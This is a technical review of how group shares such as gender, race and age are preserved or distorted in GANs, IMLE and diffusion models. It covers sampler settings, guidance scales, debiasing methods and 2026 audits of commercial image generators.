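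They write that IMLE makes mode collapse "impossible by construction". Their proof assumes that some latent code already leads the generator to an image close to a given photograph, then shows that a large enough pool will almost certainly contain such a code. The matching step can therefore find a close image if the generator can already produce one, but the proof does not show that training will make the generator able to do so. The result also covers only whether a group appears, not how often. If one code in 10,000 produced a member of some group, a pool of 100,000 codes would contain at least one such code with a probability of 99.995 per cent, but the group would still appear in only one generated face in 10,000.

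Like the VAE, IMLE trains on codes that are not typical of the random codes used to produce new images, because it matches each training photograph to the code whose image is closest, out of a large pool. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues build on a variant that discards pool images already close to a training photograph, so that training uses more typical codes.

They did not attempt ImageNet because searching for the nearest images takes too much computation on large datasets. Two months later, Vashist and Li (2026), in *ROMS-IMLE*, reached an FID of 2.56 on ImageNet using compressed images. On CelebA-HQ, their model had a recall of 0.61 and an FID of 6.70. Part of the gain came from a robust loss, which reduces the influence of photographs whose nearest generated image is a poor match. Vashist and Li argue that such mismatches usually happen by chance, when a pool contains no sample from a mode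 that the generator can draw.

The robust loss could work against minority groups. A photograph from a group that the generator cannot yet draw also has a poor match, and the loss cannot tell the two cases apart, so it could weaken the pull towards the images that IMLE was meant to protect. In a test on about 1,000 photographs of flowers, adding the robust loss cut the FID from 31.24 to 13.90 and left recall almost unchanged (0.72 before, 0.73 after), so overall coverage did not suffer. Neither Vashist and Li nor Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues report recall or generated shares for separate groups of people.

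Other researchers now use diffusion models to generate minority images. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) includes a CelebA comparison in which a classifier steers the model towards baldness, eyeglasses, moustaches and hats, much the same attributes as in the GAN studies. Kim et al. (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, fine-tune a text-to-image model with a reward for images in sparsely covered regions. The method needs no extra training images, and a penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original. The reward measures how unusual an image is, so a strange background could presumably raise it as easily as a face from a rare group.

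## Attribute frequencies in a GAN and a diffusion model trained on the same images

Diffusion models have the same kind of training objective as VAEs, so comparing one with a GAN is the nearest published substitute for counting minority faces in VAE samples. For *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, researchers at Samsung and the Montreal AI institute Mila trained GANs and diffusion models on the same photographs and measured how often attributes such as eyeglasses or a smile appeared in the generated images.

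### Why the models had no prompts or guidance

Most studies of bias in image generators examine text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, where several components can change a group's share of the images. Guidance, which pushes each image towards the prompt, makes the output less varied, and the Mila team expected it to affect shares too. One earlier study of Stable Diffusion found more bias in the images than in the training data, but another traced most of the difference to a mismatch between training captions and test prompts. Both compared the output with a subset of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. The collection has no attribute labels, and a search for relevant images can miss many of them.

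The Mila team avoided these problems by training its own models on labelled datasets without giving them the labels. Each model generated images from random noise alone, so any change in an attribute's share had to come from the trained network, the sampling method or the measurement. The datasets were CelebA, cropped and shrunk to 128×128 pixels, and DeepFashion, which has more than 800,000 photographs of clothes.

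### The measure

The team generated 10,000 images from each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. A classifier labelled these images and also the validation set, which consists of real photographs that the generator did not train on. For each attribute, the shift is

shift = |share in generated images − share in validation images|

The team averaged these shifts over many attributes. The same classifier labelled both sets, so some of its errors cancel. The team compared against the validation set because the classifier had trained on the training set and might have overfitted to it.

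The measure does not depend on a reference share, because subtracting an ideal share from both figures would leave the shift unchanged. A shift of zero means that the model matched the share in the training data, including any imbalance.

Averaging absolute differences also hides whether a minority group grew or shrank, and it counts a percentage point equally for large and small groups. The fall in bald faces from 2.2 to 0.7 per cent in Lee and colleagues' plain GAN would therefore count the same as a change from 50 to 51.5 per cent.

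### Small shifts in the diffusion model

For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses, the largest diffusion model's average shift fell to 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For attributes on a spectrum such as wavy hair, the lowest averages during training were 3.25 points on CelebA and 4.73 on DeepFashion.

Random variation in 10,000 samples is too small to explain these figures. It causes an average error of about 0.4 percentage points for an attribute found in 50 per cent of images, and less for rarer attributes. The team confirmed this by drawing random subsets of the validation set, which differed from the full set much less than the generated images did.

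However, this check does not account for error from the choice of people. CelebA's validation photographs show 1,000 people who do not appear in the training set. If each person had the same number of photographs, that choice alone would give the share of men a standard error of about 1.6 points. Part of the 0.71 could therefore come from the difference between the two sets of celebrities rather than from the generator.

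The DeepFashion figure has a different weakness. Its clear-cut group has only seven attributes, and on the validation images the classifier did not correctly identify any examples of two of them, leather and square necklines, which each made up about 1 per cent of the images. A small measured shift in attributes the classifier cannot recognize is weak evidence that the generator preserved them.

### How a slight change in appearance can change a share

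The larger shifts for attributes on a spectrum may occur because a classifier turns a continuous score into a yes or no. Suppose a classifier scores faces from 0 to 100 for youth and labels those with at least 50 as young. A generator makes all its faces look slightly younger than the real ones, which adds 2 points to each score. If 600 of 10,000 faces would otherwise have scored between 48 and 50, they are now labeled young, and the share of young faces rises by 6 percentage points. If the scores for eyeglasses also rise by 2 points but only 10 faces are that close to the boundary, the share with eyeglasses rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

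The team proved the general version. If f is the density of the scores, t the boundary and δ the amount by which every score moves, then

shift = |∫ f(x) dx|, taken from t − δ to t

For a small δ, the share changes by about f(t) × δ, where f(t) is the density at the boundary. The team classed attributes with a boundary density above 0.01 as "spectrum-based" and the rest as "non-spectrum-based", or clear-cut. On CelebA, 22 attributes were spectrum-based and 14 were clear-cut.

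The attributes closest to gender, age and skin colour fell as follows:

| Attribute | Group | Classifier's accuracy | Faces with the attribute that it found | Faces it picked that had the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Clear-cut | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Young | Spectrum | 85.6% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Pale skin | Clear-cut | 96.4% | 59.8% | 58.3% |

It is doubtful that pale skin is a clear-cut attribute. These figures imply that only about 4 per cent of the validation faces have the label, so, as with moustaches, a high accuracy means little, and the classifier missed four in ten pale faces. People also disagree about the label. In an earlier study, two annotators of 1,000 CelebA images agreed on pale skin at most 85 per cent of the time. The Mila team calls pale skin the only notable outlier in its division of the attributes.

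The division partly reflects rarity, because if few faces are pale, few can lie near the boundary, however vague the attribute is. "Male" is a better example of a clear-cut attribute, because the group is large and the classifier's scores form two well-separated clusters. A small shift for "male" is therefore good evidence that the generator preserved the group's share. A large shift for "young" could mean that the generator lost older faces or only slightly smoothed everyone's skin.

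The choice of classifier mattered less. A second classifier with a different architecture gave similar average shifts, though with it, bangs, blond hair and five o'clock shadow fell into the spectrum group. Llama 3.2-Vision, a general-purpose vision model, labelled the faces much less accurately, averaging 77 per cent compared with 92 per cent for the main classifier, and was below 70 per cent on both "young" and "pale skin".

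### BigGAN and the small diffusion model

The team's GAN was BigGAN, a 2018 architecture. BigGAN and the large diffusion model had similar scores on Feature Likelihood Divergence, which combines quality, variety and novelty, but BigGAN had considerably larger shifts for both kinds of attribute. The team plots this comparison as curves but reports no averages for BigGAN, so the exact gap is unclear.

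The team suggests that mode collapse "may" explain BigGAN's larger shifts but did not test this. The explanation is less convincing because a smaller diffusion model in the same experiments, with a quarter as many channels in its bottleneck layer, shifted about as much as BigGAN by the end of training. That model had a worse quality score and no discriminator, so limited capacity is enough to produce shifts of this size without adversarial training.

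Both models also produced more "washed out" images with less detail than the large diffusion model. Washed-out faces could shift many classifier scores slightly, which would change the shares of spectrum attributes even if the generator had not lost any group. The washed-out look would less easily explain the larger shifts in clear-cut attributes.

### Coverage, proportions and the choice of checkpoint

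Diversity metrics mostly measure whether a model's images cover the modes of the data, but the team argues that evaluations of bias should compare the modes' relative proportions. The training curves support this distinction. On CelebA, the quality scores levelled off after about 300,000 training steps, while the attribute shifts kept fluctuating. On DeepFashion, the quality scores improved throughout training, but the shifts stopped improving and rose slightly after about 200,000 steps. The checkpoint with the best quality score therefore may not have the smallest shift, so a developer who wants accurate proportions has to measure them separately.

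Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, give a theoretical reason why stopping training at a single point may not suit every group. They analysed a simplified diffusion model trained on a mixture of bell curves. The model learned classes with more internal variety first, and a class's share of the data affected the order less. A model could therefore start memorizing one class before it had properly learned another. Experiments with full-sized networks on small pictures of clothing gave qualitatively similar results. The theory suggests that a model may learn a minority's photographs late if they are few and similar to one another. However, Nicoletti and colleagues did not measure how often each class appeared in the output.

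### Limits of the comparison

The Mila team used two datasets and one GAN architecture and did not train a VAE, so its results are only indirect evidence for the claim that VAEs preserve minorities better than GANs. The team acknowledges that the small shifts may not carry over to other data.

CelebA also covers a narrow range of people, since it contains only celebrities in polished and fairly uniform photographs. Its gender label is binary, and its "attractive" label presents a subjective judgment as a fact about a face. It has no labels for race, and its label for pale skin is a poor substitute. DeepFashion's attributes describe clothes, so only CelebA has labels relevant to groups of people.

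### Deeper networks and missing men

Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, reached a less reassuring conclusion, also with diffusion models that had no prompts or guidance. They varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages in which the network compresses an image into a more abstract form. Men are the smaller gender group in CelebA, and their share fell as the networks got deeper:

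| Encoding blocks | Men among 10,000 generated faces | Diversity score (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% | 22.91 |
| 2, in a larger network | 40.85% | 23.26 |
| 3 | 39.18% | 23.17 |
| 4 | 37.22% | 25.65 |
| 5 | 30.36% | 28.03 |
| 6 | 28.85% | 29.12 |

Men made up 41.68 per cent of the training images, and their share of the deepest network's images was almost a third lower. The larger two-block network has about as many parameters as the six-block one, which suggests that depth, rather than the number of parameters, caused the drop. The diversity score rose, so the images became more varied while the share of men became less accurate.

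Hakemi and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten 6s and 9s mixed in proportions from 60:40 to 90:10. The two-block model roughly matched these proportions, and deeper models generated fewer of the rarer digit.

Their explanation treats a diffusion model as a memory. A shallow network stores many separate memories, and a deep one merges neighbouring memories into one that tends to resemble the majority. Suppose memories merge in groups of three and each merged memory takes the class of at least two of its members. A group with 30 per cent of the memories would shrink to 21.6 per cent after one round of merging and 12 per cent after two. Two equal groups would stay equal. The argument depends on an analogy between a trained network and a simpler kind of memory, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theory.

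The CelebA result conflicts with the Mila team's small shifts. A drop of 12.8 points for "male" alone would add 0.92 points to an average over 14 clear-cut attributes, which exceeds the Mila team's entire average of 0.71. The share of men therefore cannot have fallen that much in images from the Mila team's large model. Differences in architecture and training probably explain the conflict. Hakemi and colleagues list a diversity score for each depth but no quality score, so it is hard to judge whether the deeper networks trained as well as the shallow ones.

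### Other evidence of amplification without guidance

For *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023), Perera and Patel trained an unguided diffusion model on 28,760 FairFace photographs, of which 42.5 per cent showed Black people and the rest white people. Their race classifier labelled only 34 per cent of the generated faces Black. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on real photographs, and errors at that rate could account for at most 3 points of the 8.5-point drop. On FFHQ, the share of women rose from 55.3 to 58 per cent. Faces over 50 became rarer, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper prints the same age percentages for the generated faces as for the training data.

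Perera and Patel also trained diffusion models and StyleGAN2-ADA on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 photographs. The diffusion models generated more women than men when trained on 300 or 10,000 FFHQ photographs, but more men when trained on 1,000. These reversals look more like variation between training runs than a consistent bias towards one gender. With the larger subsets, the GAN preserved the balance better than the diffusion model.

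This is the opposite of the Mila team's ranking, but the two studies used different GANs. Maluleke and colleagues also found that StyleGAN2-ADA kept racial shares close to those of its training data when sampled without truncation. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that diffusion models preserve shares better than GANs.

A diffusion model can also distort class frequencies when the data has no minority. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, studied models trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes each make up 10 per cent of the photographs. Frogs made up 19 per cent of the images generated by DDPM, an early diffusion model, and dogs and ships made up about 6 per cent each. EDM, a newer model, was much closer, with a typical class appearing about 10 per cent more or less often than in the training data. Because no class was in the majority,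 merging memories into the majority cannot explain these errors.

Khilar then corrected EDM's shares during sampling by using a classifier to push images slightly towards the under-produced classes. The average imbalance fell from 0.119 to 0.074 on a log scale, while the FID rose only from 12.93 to 12.98. This agrees with the Mila team's finding that quality scores can fail to reflect errors in group shares.

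### The sampler's part in the shift

Some of the distortion in a trained diffusion model comes from the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. The network learns the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. When two groups of images are far apart and have almost no noise, the direction near one group is the same however large the other is, so it carries almost no information about their shares. With more noise the groups overlap, and the direction in the overlap depends on which group is larger. The network can learn the shares from these intermediate noise levels, but the sampler has to pass through them accurately enough to use that information.

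They tested this on handwritten 1s and 8s, with 1s making up 40 per cent. With a standard noise schedule, the generated share of 1s was within 1 per cent of its correct value. With a schedule designed to pass quickly over the informative noise levels, it was off by 31 per cent of that value, or about 12 percentage points. The digits looked about as good in both cases. The proof covers only two bell-shaped groups and a network that has learned its task well, so it shows that accurate shares are possible but does not guarantee them for faces.

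Khilar found a similar effect in EDM. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of 256 steps, the class imbalance was roughly twice that of the network itself, and increasing the steps to 512 reduced it. The Mila team compared two samplers on CelebA and found smaller shifts with DDIM, which can skip steps. The team used DDIM for its main experiments to get less biased images, so its reported shifts are smaller than the other sampler would have given.

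Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, studied pairings of features instead of the frequency of each one. They trained models on faces where young people were mostly women and old people mostly men, and on digits that each usually appeared on a particular background colour. With the standard DDPM sampler, changing the number of steps did not strengthen the pairing of age and gender. With EDM's sampler, the same trained network produced weaker pairings with few steps and stronger ones with many. On the digits, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise as it ran, and more noise made the pairing stronger. Roos and colleagues suggest that each addition of noise can move an unfinished image onto a different path, and that most paths lead to the common pairing.

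## How guidance changes group shares in diffusion models

The diffusion models in these comparisons mostly generated faces from random noise alone. When people type a prompt into an image generator, the program applies guidance, which pushes each unfinished image towards the prompt. Guidance makes images clearer but less varied, much as truncation does for StyleGAN. It can also shrink a group's share of the images, even if the network by itself would generate that group at nearly the right rate. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) measured how much of the error in a group's share comes from the network and how much from guidance.

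### How guidance reweights images

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. Guidance adds a second direction, in which the image fits the request better. Write p(x) for the density that the model gives an image without guidance, f(x) for how well the image fits the request, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w for the guidance scale. Guidance aims for a new density that is proportional to

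p(x) × f(x)^w

At w = 0 the second factor is always 1, so guidance has no effect. As w rises, images with a high f gain weight relative to the rest.

In classifier guidance, f is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the requested label. Text-to-image systems usually use classifier-free guidance instead. At every step, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one with an empty "null" prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the density with the prompt to the density without it serves as f.

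The numbering of the guidance scale varies. Classifier guidance is off at w = 0. For classifier-free guidance, Kim and colleagues use w = 1 to mean the model's prediction for the prompt with no exaggeration, while Roos and colleagues number that setting 0. The default scales are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, and users can change them.

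### Model bias and guidance bias

Kim and colleagues define the total bias as a group's generated share minus its reference share, and split it in two:

total bias = (share at scale w − share at the starting scale) + (share at the starting scale − reference share)

The total bias in a group's share is the sum of the guidance bias and the model bias. The guidance bias is the change in the group's share between the starting guidance scale and the scale in use, and the model bias is the difference between its share at the starting scale and the reference share. For an ordinary model, guidance is off at the starting scale. Suppose the reference share for women is 50 per cent, and a model generates 40 per cent women without guidance and 25 per cent with it. The total bias is −25 points, with −15 from guidance and −10 from the model. The two biases can also have opposite signs, so a model can produce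 equal shares at one scale and unequal shares at every other.

### A group with a fifth of the images

Take a model that gives a minority 20 per cent of its images without guidance. The guiding classifier gives every minority image a score of 0.8 and every majority image 0.9, perhaps because it learned the label mostly from the majority. Each image's weight is its score to the power w, and the minority's share follows from the weights:

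| Guidance scale w | Weight of a minority image | Weight of a majority image | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 7% |

Each increase of 1 in the guidance scale w multiplies the minority's odds by 8/9. A difference of a tenth in the scores therefore reduces the group's share by almost two thirds at w = 10.

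The fall from 20 to 18 per cent at w = 1 is not an error if the classifier's scores are correct, because 18 per cent is then the group's true share among images with that label. In that case, only the losses at higher scales amplify an imbalance in the data.

A minority group can lose share even when its average score equals the majority's. Suppose every minority image scores 0.8, while half of the majority's images score 0.7 and the other half 0.9, so both groups average 0.8. At w = 1 the minority keeps its 20 per cent share, but this falls to 17.8 per cent at w = 5 and 12.5 per cent at w = 10, because high powers favour the majority's best-scoring images. Kim and colleagues prove that the shares stay constant at every scale if the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

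That proof, like the table, concerns the target distribution, which real sampling only approximates. An image halfway through denoising could still turn into many different pictures. To sample the target exactly, the sampler would have to weight the noisy image by the average of f^w over those pictures, but guidance uses the average of f, raised to the power w. The two weights agree at w = 1 and can differ widely at other scales. If a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture with a score of 0.9 and one with a score of 0.1, its weight at w = 5 should be 0.295, but guidance gives it 0.031. For the images a sampler produces, Kim and colleagues prove that equal score distributions protect the shares only in an idealized case, in which the data follow a single bell curve and the logarithm of f changes linearly across it.

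### Coloured digits

To study the whole range of guidance scales, Kim and colleagues returned to handwritten digits. They coloured each image red or green, with the share of red images rising in even steps from 20 per cent for one digit to 80 per cent for another. The digits stand in for occupations and the colours for genders. The researchers then trained a diffusion model on this dataset and used it to generate images of each digit.

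With guidance off, group shares in the generated images differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points, so the model bias was small. The gap widened as the guidance scale rose, and about two thirds of the increase occurred between the two lowest scales. Tests on text-to-image models often leave out the lowest scales because the images look poor, so they can miss much of the effect.

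A simplified version of classifier-free guidance helps to explain the pattern. If colour is the only thing about an image that matters, the odds of red at scale w are

odds with the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds with the null prompt)^(w − 1)

For the digit that is red in 20 per cent of images, the odds of red are 0.25 with the prompt and 1 with the null prompt, since half of all the digits are red. The red share would fall from 20 per cent at w = 1 to 5.9 per cent at w = 2 and 1.5 per cent at w = 3. Real images differ in more than colour, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the change but a poor guide to its size.

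### When guidance favours the smaller group

By the same formula, guidance increases the share of any group that is more common with the prompt than with the null prompt, even if the group is a minority in both. If women were 30 per cent of the images for a prompt and 20 per cent for the null prompt, their share would rise to 42 per cent at w = 2.

Kim and colleagues produced such a reversal on the digits by guiding one diffusion model with two classifiers, one trained on the original digits and the other on digits with the colour shares swapped. Guidance with the first classifier increased the share of each digit's usual colour, and guidance with the second reduced it. Whether guidance increases the majority's share therefore depends on the guiding function. The share grows in the common case where that function and the model favour the same group.

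Text-to-image models also show exceptions. For some occupations, stronger guidance moved the share of women closer to half. In a test of Stable Diffusion 3 with four racial groups, stronger guidance raised the largest group's share and lowered a smaller group's for "author", but did the reverse for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", it raised the shares of two groups.

### Occupations in text-to-image models

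Kim and colleagues then prompted three text-to-image models for photographs of people in 33 occupations, at five guidance scales each. A classifier labelled each person as male or female, and the team discarded images classified with low confidence. For each occupation, we take the share of the more common gender at the guidance scale where that share was highest. The table gives the average of these shares over the occupations. The percentages are calculated from the published deviations from 50 per cent.

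| Model | Guidance scales | Ordinary guidance | Corrected guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 93.0% | 86.6% |
| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 94.3% | 86.0% |

For FLUX.2, the share of women in images of a typical occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales. Stronger guidance increased the share of men in 50 of the 52 combinations of occupation and wording where most US workers in the occupation are men, but it increased the share of women in only 19 of the 48 where most are women. For Stable Diffusion 3, the counts were 39 of 52 and 34 of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

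The null prompt may explain why guidance raises the share of women in some occupations and lowers it in others. The share tended to rise with guidance if it started above about 61 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3, or 63 per cent on FLUX.2, and to fall if it started below. By the simplified formula, that turning point is the null prompt's share of women, so both models would generate mostly women when given no prompt. Guidance would then reduce the share of women in an occupation that started at 55 per cent. When Kim and colleagues shifted the null prompt towards men, the turning points fell to 52 and 50 per cent and the imbalance shrank, which is good evidence for this explanation. They suspect that developers rebalanced the training data or objective in favour of women. If so, the rebalancing backfired at the guidance scales people use, but neither model's training data are public.

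Most audits fix the guidance scale, so they cannot separate the two kinds of bias. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, all at a scale of 7.5. Men made up 77.0 per cent of the images from version 1.5, 77.3 per cent from 2.1, 81.0 per cent from SDXL and 70.1 per cent from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The share of faces classified as white rose from 56.7 per cent in the oldest model to 62.0 per cent in the newest.

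A scale of 7.5 is the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but slightly above the default for Stable Diffusion 3, so the same scale does not represent the same strength of guidance in both models. Gupta and Brown also compare the images with US workforce figures, so their "amplification gap" measures how far a group's share of the images is from its share of the workforce. By this measure, faithfully reproducing skewed training data would count as amplification.

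### Correcting the guidance

The correction in the table, which Kim and colleagues call StayFair, changes the guiding function, not the diffusion model. For classifier guidance, they retrain the classifier with a penalty for differences in how its scores are distributed in the two groups. They tested this on CelebA with a model that generates faces of all kinds and a classifier that steers it towards one attribute. For smiling faces, the share of women varied by 20.6 points across guidance scales with the ordinary classifier and by 3.5 points with the retrained one. For blond hair, the figures were 39.2 and 12.4 points.

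Part of what the retrained classifier removed was a pattern in the training data. Women are about 58 per cent of all faces in CelebA but about 65 per cent of the smiling ones, so an accurate generator of smiling faces would produce about 7 percentage points more women than an accurate generator of all faces. Holding the share constant from w = 0 suits someone who wants smiling faces to have the same gender balance as all faces, but it moves the output away from the share among smiling faces in the training data.

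Classifier-free guidance has no classifier to retrain, so StayFair instead shifts the numerical code of the null prompt along the direction from "female" to "male" or back. Guidance subtracts the null prediction, so shifting the null prompt towards men results in more images of women. Each prompt needs its own shift. On FLUX.2, this method cut the variation between guidance scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points, while measures of image quality and fit to the prompt barely changed.

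Finding the shift takes the most computation. The full search generates images at three guidance scales for each candidate shift, then refines the best candidates. If each check used 100 images, trying six candidates would take 1,800 images per prompt. A faster version generates five images at the lowest scale and five at the highest, counts the women, and looks up a shift in a table built from earlier searches. Over 132 combinations of occupation and wording on Stable Diffusion 3, the average deviation from an equal split was 38.8 points with ordinary guidance, 35.8 with the lookup and 34.4 with the full search.

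Five images are a small sample. A prompt that gives 20 per cent women will produce no women in about a third of such samples, and a badly chosen shift can make the imbalance worse. Even a perfect shift would leave the model bias in place, so 86 per cent of FLUX.2's images for a typical occupation could still show one gender after the correction.

Likewise, removing the model bias does not remove the guidance bias. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned by other researchers to balance genders at a guidance scale of 7.5, but its gender balance still varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. Fine-tuning at randomly chosen scales reduced the variation to 12.0 points but raised the average deviation from an equal split from 14.1 to 16.5 points. Adding StayFair to the model fine-tuned at 7.5 cut the variation to 9.4 points and left the average deviation about the same, at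 13.8 points.

### The sampler's settings

Roos and colleagues also varied guidance on the models they had trained on digits and faces, and found that increasing it strengthened the association between digit and background colour and between age and gender. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the association in the generated images was weaker than in the training data, and with strong guidance it was stronger. The same trained network can therefore reduce or amplify an imbalance, depending on the sampling settings.

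The number of steps also affected group shares in a commercial-scale model. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, so women's share fell from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent, a loss of about three quarters. Chance is an unlikely cause, because even the smallest sample had 673 images, and at that size a share of 1.3 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The image quality score levelled off after relatively few steps while the share of men kept rising, so a developer could stop at that point and keep more women in the images with no visible loss of quality.

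They attribute this to numerical errors that a few large steps make early on, which push some images off the common path. They think later steps repair the picture without undoing the change. They also argue that the distribution a model has learned is the one it produces with very many steps. On that view, using few steps hides some of the model's bias, and 98.7 per cent describes Stable Diffusion 2.1 more accurately.

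Roos and colleagues suggested that the cause on the digits was noise pushing images onto the common path. This cannot explain the lawyer result, because that test used a sampler that adds no fresh noise. On the digits, noise added near the start or end of denoising had almost no effect on the pairings, but noise added in between changed them. This fits the finding of Dennehy and colleagues that the information about group shares lies at intermediate noise levels.

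### Setting the shares directly

A developer can also choose the shares and steer the images to match. D'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, do this without retraining the diffusion model and without labelled photographs:

1. The developer describes each value of an attribute in a sentence, such as "a photo of a young person", and sets a quota for each value.
2. An image-text encoder, a network that places pictures and sentences in one shared space, converts the sentences into directions in that space.
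3. At each denoising step, a small added network estimates where each unfinished image will end up in the space.
4. The program assigns every image in the batch to a value. It fills the quotas exactly and, as far as they allow, gives each image the value it is already closest to.
5. Guidance pushes each image towards its assigned value.

The added network needs training only once per diffusion model and then works for any attribute that can be described in words. The table gives the discrepancy between achieved and equal shares for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on occupation prompts, where 0 means equal shares. The last column gives the lowest discrepancy among six other methods, all of which use labels or training specific to the attribute.

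| Attribute | Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone | Debias Anything | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.200 | 0.046 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.206 | 0.049 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.195 | 0.175 |

If the discrepancy is the straight-line distance between the two sets of shares, 0.564 corresponds to a 90:10 split between the genders and 0.200 to a 64:36 split. For each attribute, at least one rival method did better, but none got below 0.21 on all three. On a model that takes no prompts and was trained on celebrity portraits, the method came much closer to equal shares, reducing the discrepancy from 0.257 to 0.008 for gender, from 0.606 to 0.008 for race and from 0.666 to 0.065 for eyeglasses.

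Steering can reduce variety within a group. In one set of published examples, guidance towards equal numbers of men and women made every face centred and front-facing. D'Audiffret and colleagues add guidance towards unusual images, and in their examples the poses and ages became more varied again. The method also cannot steer towards images that the model hardly ever makes, and male nurses remained rare. Steering one attribute can change another, as when guidance towards eyeglasses changed the ratio of men to women. The quotas apply within a batch, so they don't guarantee balance across users who each ask for a single image.

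These tests used equal shares as the target, and most were run only once. The method will enforce any target, including a bad one, and d'Audiffret and colleagues point out that it can also set a group's share to zero.

### Image generators in 2026

Recent measurements of deployed systems show large imbalances that differ between products. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) gave Midjourney 134 prompts about 67 occupations without naming a gender, and 73.9 per cent of the images showed a man. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that for prompts such as "a person", Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly generated women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly generated men. About 94 per cent of GPT's images for "a person" had one of the two lightest of six skin types. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026)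 compares images with US census data. Google's Imagen-4 Fast underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5 per cent. On average, about 31 per cent of its images would have to change racial category to match the census (a distance of 0.312). None of these studies had the systems' training data, so they can measure the gap from a reference share but not how much of it comes from the data, the network or the guidance.

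The wording of the prompt also affects group shares. When Kamali and colleagues named the occupation, 82.1 per cent of Midjourney's images showed men, compared with 65.7 per cent when they described the work instead ("someone who helps people in hospital"). The gender shown changed for 15 occupations, from a man to a woman in 13 of them. Group shares also vary with the number of people in the picture. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found no significant bias towards men in GPT Image 2's group scenes, and a much weaker bias in Imagen 4's group scenes than in its pictures of one person.

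Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the male share across five phrasings of each prompt. It rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each phrasing had only 20 images, so for an occupation with 80 per cent men, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 9 points. Most of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 figure could be noise, while the Stable Diffusion 3 Medium figure is harder to explain by chance.

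Seshadri and colleagues, whom Roos and colleagues cite, traced much, but not all, of Stable Diffusion's apparent gender amplification to the mismatch between detailed training captions and short test prompts. The right training share for "a lawyer" is therefore uncertain even when the training images are public, so Roos and colleagues reported only how the share of male lawyers changed with the sampler's settings.

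Because wording matters so much, some researchers change the prompt and leave the generator alone, which also works on commercial systems whose networks are private. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a program that looks up common stereotypes related to a prompt, has a language model rewrite the prompt, and accepts the rewrite if it scores well for inclusiveness and stays close to the original meaning. In tests on eight generators, gender, race and age became more balanced overall. Some results got worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers attribute to the systems' safety filters and to conflicts between cultural details in the rewritten prompts.
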